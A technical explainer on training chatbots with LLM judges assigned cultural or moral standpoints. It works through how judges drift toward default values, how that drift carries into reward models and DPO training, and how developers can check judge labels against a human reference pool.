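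The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train judges to write criteria suited to the culture before giving a verdict. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and received more if its criteria made the correct verdict more probable. On questions about Arabic, Chinese and Japanese culture, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in picking the best of four answers rose from 62.6% to 78.8%, and superficial edits affected its scores less. An existing training method reached 75.5% in a comparable set-up, so the new reward accounts for only a small part of the gain.

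This is the closest published case to training a value-conditioned judge, but it mostly concerns knowledge. To produce the wrong answers, the researchers gave models reference material that didn't match the culture in question. Of the four subjects in their benchmark, the reward models they tested did worst on values.

A developer can match the answers in each pair for length, tone and layout, and also keep a separate test set in which the more formal answer is the less dutiful one. If the trained judge does much worse on that set, it has learned to favor formality rather than dutifulness.

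### Cost, data and auditing

| | Prompting | Reweighting | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts needed to build it | None, or a few examples | 128 to 256 | Usually thousands |
| Calls per pair | One | 12 with six attributes | One |
| What a developer can inspect | The prompt | The prompts and weights | The training data and test results |
| Changing the standpoint | Rewrite the prompt | Fit new weights | Retrain, unless the judge already learned it |

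Training takes more computation at the start but little afterwards. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan estimate that repeating all their experiments would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, though a single training run needs a fraction of that. Training can also capture priorities that vary from question to question, which a single set of weights can't. Cao and colleagues suggest this is why fine-tuning on all their labels beat reweighting on three of four judges.

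Once a judge has been trained to hold a different value system, nobody can read its priorities any more. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a compromise that fits a reward model to a rubric, changes the weights on chosen criteria, including political ones, and fine-tunes a chatbot on answers that score well under the new weights. Anyone can read the criterion weights used to select the training data, though the chatbot's own parameters remain opaque.

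Much of the evidence for training also comes from survey answers and scenario labels rather than from ranking answers. A model can learn what a group believes without using those beliefs to rank answers, as with religious doctrine. Before paying for a full training run, a developer could fine-tune a model on existing survey answers and measure the adoption rate on a few hundred conflict pairs that the pool has ranked.

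## What an unfaithful judge does to the models it trains

A developer who trains a chatbot on the Confucian judge's verdicts usually keeps only the winner of each pair. In the example with 200 pairs, dropping the 8 ties leaves 42 labeled conflict pairs, 20 for the Confucian answer and 22 for the default one.

### What the reward model learns

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn such labels into rewards. It gives each answer a number *r* and uses the same formula as the Plackett–Luce model does for two texts, written here in terms of the gap between the numbers:

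probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>)

If the two rewards are equal, B has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if B's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible.

Suppose the reward model can detect only which answer in each pair is more Confucian, so it learns one reward gap for all 42 pairs. The best-fitting gap is ln(20/22), or about −0.10, because it predicts the observed share of 20 out of 42. The reward model therefore gives the more Confucian answer a slightly lower reward, even though these are the subjects where the standpoint was supposed to matter.

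With 42 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.7 to +0.5, so the negative estimate could be due to chance. It's safer to conclude that the labels carry almost no Confucian signal. If each label came from a random member of a group in which 70% prefer the Confucian answer, the expected gap would be about ln(70/30), or 0.85.

A small gap can still have a large effect. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. At the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of writing B instead of A by *e*<sup>gap/β</sup>. With β at 0.1, a gap of ln(20/22) multiplies them by 0.39, so a chatbot that began with even odds would write B only 28% of the time. The same effect occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)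 explains that DPO is a rearrangement of the same penalised problem.

The developer could easily miss all of this, because 167 of the 192 labelled pairs (87%) match the pool. The true gap could also be worse than −0.10, because if the winners of the ordinary pairs tend to leave decisions to the user, the reward model will learn to reward autonomy from those pairs too.

### Why models for different traditions become alike

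Now suppose the developer trains a second chatbot with a liberal individualist judge. Let *d* be the default reward for an answer, and let *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> be the rewards that perfectly faithful Confucian and liberal judges would give it. If each real judge moves only a fraction *s* of the way from the default to its target, the rewards are:

Confucian judge: *d* + *s*(*t*<sub>1</sub> − *d*)

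Liberal judge: *d* + *s*(*t*<sub>2</sub> − *d*)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *s*(*t*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub>), because the default cancels out. The two chatbots therefore learn rewards that differ by only *s* times the true difference between the traditions. The fraction *s* is the shift ratio, applied to rewards. If *s* is 0, both chatbots learn the same thing, even if the developer labels them differently.

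Here is the care-home pair with invented numbers and *s* at 0.4. Each figure is the reward for B minus the reward for A.

| | Faithful judge | Default | Real judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.04 |
| Liberal individualist | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.76 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 0 | 0.80 |

With β at 1 and even starting odds, faithful judges would lead the Confucian chatbot to write B 73% of the time and the liberal one 27%. With the real judges, the rates are 51% and 32%. The Confucian chatbot is 22 percentage points from its target and the liberal one 5, because both move towards the default and the liberal tradition was already close to it. If *s* fell below 0.375, the Confucian chatbot would write A more often than B.

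The derivation assumes that both chatbots have the same starting model, prompts and β, that training reaches its ideal solution, and that the rewards are on a common scale. It also assumes that the judges' errors lie on the straight line through the default and the target, which rules out most kinds of caricature. A simple overshoot still fits, with *s* above 1, and would push the chatbots too far apart. An adoption rate of 40% doesn't imply that *s* is 0.4, because the adoption rate counts verdicts and *s* measures distance.

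The weakest assumption is that *s* is the same for every standpoint and every answer. Claude's one-sided resistance to the authority prompt in the human-rights study suggests otherwise. So does *MedConstBench* (2026), which put four constitutions in the prompts of ten models and scored their answers on medical ethics. Scores for autonomy and justice moved the most, while beneficence started high and barely changed. If *s* differs between the two judges, the default no longer cancels out, and the chatbots may differ in ways that followers of neither tradition would recognise.

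### Feedback from Democrats and Republicans

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this derivation, though it used simulated users instead of a language-model judge. The experiment trained pairs of identical models with DPO. One model in each pair received feedback from simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other received feedback from the reverse mix. Each simulated user preferred the answer most popular with their party in real surveys.

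On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies of each model chose different answers 12.1% of the time for Mistral-7B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the copy that received mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average.

The researchers then replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population, using a smaller Qwen model.

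| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Shared feedback roughly mimics drift, since a drifting judge gives both chatbots some of the same default labels. The middle rows are close to the 24.9%, 17.9% and 10.8% that a straight line between the first and last rows would give, so the divergence shrank roughly in proportion, as the derivation predicts. But each row comes from a single run of one very small model, and some of the disagreement is probably due to random variation in training.

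Training labels on one subject can also affect a model's answers on another. When the researchers removed a whole policy area from training, the Qwen2.5-1.5B copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions in that area. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two models. A judge's errors about family duty might therefore change what a chatbot says about work or money.

Törnberg and colleagues see shared feedback as a possible benefit because it could stop political groups from ending up with separate sources of information. A developer might likewise prefer chatbots that differ less than the traditions do, but that is a reason to choose a common target openly. Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling feedback shifts the question to whose preferences define the target. With a drifting judge, the target is the judge's default values.

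### Training under different constitutions

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare models trained under two constitutions. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The votes divided people into two opinion groups. The researchers scored each proposal by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, so a rule with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other scored 0.45. They kept proposals that scored at least about 0.72. They then trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds.

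The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. On political survey questions, the models did not measurably differ in which groups they resembled most. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less similar to every group's answers, probably because it declined to answer more often.

A drifting judge could have caused the flat political result, but a faithful judge could have produced it too. The scoring method removed rules the two groups disagreed on, and about half of the ideas appeared in both constitutions. Both models were also trained on the same prompts, written to provoke harmful answers, so the two constitutions may have favored different answers in only a few pairs. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. Their experiment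 shows that a new constitution can change a model, but not how much of the constitution the model learned.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a judge and the resulting models together. They had Llama 3 8B choose between answers under each of 185 principles, and its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time. They then trained one model on the 58 principles of Anthropic's constitution and another on a selected 15. A separate copy of Llama 3 8B compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, one principle at a time.

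Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained models won about 46% of comparisons, so by this measure they followed the constitution slightly less closely than before training. Win rates for the model trained on all 58 ranged from 62.7% on avoiding aggression to 23.3% on ethical sensitivity. Both models did better on safety tests, however, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have thought the constitution had worked.

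The study doesn't link the judge's errors to the models' errors. The people had chosen answers for being helpful or harmless, not for following each principle, so the 57.8% figure doesn't measure fidelity. Because Llama 3 8B is a small model, some of the low win rates could come from its own mistakes.

A newer method trains a model to follow whatever constitution is in its prompt. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired each training prompt with a random selection from 125 principles. The model drafted an answer, criticised it against the principles, and either kept or revised it. Much of the reward came from a judge's comparisons. On principles outside the training set, a judge preferred the trained models' answers to those from ordinary prompting 82.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the model.

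This method would preserve the link between a response and the standpoint it was judged by, which a dataset of winning responses loses, because the model still needs the standpoint in its prompt. However, the principles came from what people generally want of chatbots, such as friendliness, rather than from rival moral traditions. A judge also scored the results, so if the judging was skewed the same way in training and testing, the win rates wouldn't show it. The researchers checked their evaluation judge against people and left out legal questions because they had trouble validating the judge on them.

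No published study appears to have measured both how faithfully a judge applies an assigned standpoint and how faithfully a model trained on that judge's verdicts applies it. A developer could adapt Törnberg and colleagues' design to do this by training one copy of a model on the Confucian pool's labels, another on the Confucian judge's and a third on the default judge's. Members of the pool would then compare all three on new conflict pairs.

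### A preference model for each principle

Another approach is to split the judge's task by principle before training. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers on about a dozen principles, such as factuality, empathy and sycophancy, and trained a separate preference model for each principle. A formula then combined the models' scores into one reward. People preferred a Llama 2 7B model trained this way to one trained with a single preference model.

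The developer can change the priorities later without collecting new labels. When Williams fitted the weights to human preferences, the weight on sycophancy had the opposite sign to the others, which he took to mean that people preferred the more sycophantic answers. A developer who disagreed with that preference could set the weight to zero. Raising the weight on duty to parents would have the same effect as reweighting the judge, and it would also go wrong if the judge misidentified the more dutiful answer.

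Williams tried several formulas, including a weighted sum and the lowest score on any principle, and found no clear difference between them. The choice could matter more for moral values. Take answer C, which tells the user to quit their job and nurse their mother alone, and suppose the preference models give these scores:

| Answer | Duty | Harmony | Weighted sum (0.7 and 0.3) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
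| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.1 |

The weighted sum rewards C most, and a chatbot trained on it would learn to recommend extreme sacrifice. Using the lowest score favours B, but it would give no credit for extra duty once an answer's harmony score was lower than its duty score. A developer would therefore need to compare both formulas with the pool's rankings.

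### Constitutions that record disagreement

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that citizens and developers keep revising a national model's constitution. Each provision would have one of three statuses. A settled provision has broad agreement, a contested one includes minority versions alongside the main text, and an underdetermined one leaves the matter open until someone uses the model. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement over it survives informed discussion, is about values rather than facts, and comes from a group rather than scattered individuals.

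These statuses could help a developer find conflict pairs, since a minority version records where a group's values differ, but they don't help the judge apply that version. If the judge drifts, the training labels will no longer reflect the minority's position, even though the document still includes it.

The researchers tested the process only in a simulation of 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee. When well-meaning developers held half the seats, the process kept out nearly all harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. The simulation did not include training any models, and the paper assumes that training on the finished document works.

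A constitution can also misstate what its writers want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people may agree with a principle without having a considered view, and that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" may get different levels of support. It suggests making people choose between principles to test whether their agreement predicts how they judge particular cases. The pool's verdicts on conflict pairs would provide the same test.

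### Sending disagreements to people

A developer who can't have people label every pair might run two judges assigned different standpoints and send people only the pairs on which the judges disagree. This misses cases where both judges drift back to the same default, because they then agree and nobody reviews the pair.

Suppose the liberal judge gives the default verdict on all 200 pairs. It then disagrees with the Confucian judge on 23 of them, which are the 20 conflict pairs that the Confucian judge got right and the 3 ordinary pairs that it got wrong. Reviewers who read only these 23 pairs correct the 3 wrong labels but never see the 22 wrong labels on conflict pairs. They would also find about 3 errors by reading 23 labelled pairs at random, so adding the liberal judge does not help in this example.

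Adding judges that share the same defaults doesn't help either, just as agreement among models couldn't identify a faithful Sunni judge. This limits methods such as *EigenBench* (2025), which combines models' judgments of one another under constitutions for value systems such as conservatism and deep ecology.

Some other ways of choosing pairs don't depend on the judges disagreeing:

- Pan and colleagues suggest giving people priority on pairs that the rubric leaves undecided. The developer identifies these from each answer's scores on the criteria, so it doesn't matter whether the judges agree on a winner.
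- If a stated priority does settle the pair, the developer can work out the winner from the criterion scores and compare it with the judge's overall verdict. A mismatch exposes drift in the final choice, but not a misreading of what counts as dutiful.
- The developer can sample pairs on which the standpoint made no difference to the verdict. There are 169 of these in the example, and a random 50 would include six or seven of the wrong labels. Sampling mainly from subjects such as family duty should find more.

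The reviewers need to be members of the reference pool, because general crowdworkers may share the judge's default values and would then approve the labels that need correcting.

Disagreement between the same judge's verdicts with and without its standpoint is more useful. In the example, the standpoint changed the winner on 23 pairs, and 20 of the new verdicts were right. Training only on those pairs would give a gap of ln(20/3), or 1.9, in the Confucian direction. But a judge that caricatures the standpoint also changes its verdicts, and some verdicts change by chance between runs, so people would need to check a sample of these pairs too.

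### Deciding whether to use the labels

Before training, the developer needs the pool's verdicts on at least 200 conflict pairs, plus ordinary pairs and pairs with one moderate and one extreme answer. The main figure is the share of labelled conflict pairs on which the judge agrees with the pool. The developer compares it with one half, where the reward gap changes sign, and with how often one pool member agrees with the majority of the others. The rules below are working rules, not an established standard.

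| Result | What to do with the labels |
|---|---|
| The share is close to a single member's, and the judge prefers moderate answers where the pool does | Use them on all subjects |
| The share is clearly above half but well below a single member's | Use them, but add the pool's own labels on conflict pairs |
| The share is below half or can't be distinguished from it, but the judge does well on ordinary pairs | Use them only on subjects with few conflict pairs |
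| The judge prefers extreme answers that the pool rejects, or does badly on ordinary pairs | Stop, and repair or replace the judge |
| No members of the standpoint are available to check the verdicts | Don't claim that the model follows the standpoint |

The example falls in the third row, with 20 out of 42. The developer should use the pool's verdicts on the test pairs to pick the low-conflict subjects, rather than ask the judge which subjects are contested. On those subjects the developer may as well use the judge without a standpoint, since the standpoint adds little and in the example made the judge slightly worse.

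This division of labour fits Coyne's advice to split annotation into dimensions and choose the right source for each. A judge can assess whether an answer is clear and accurate, while members of the pool decide what a child owes a parent. For a community's standards, Coyne also favours recording the share of people who chose each answer, not just the most popular answer.

A chatbot trained without the contested subjects keeps the defaults it started with on them, so leaving them out doesn't make it neutral. Training on other subjects may also shift those defaults, as it did in the Qwen models. The developer should therefore train a small model first and have pool members compare its answers on new conflict pairs with the starting model's. If they prefer the starting model's answers, the developer should stop and discard the labels, however well the judge scored.
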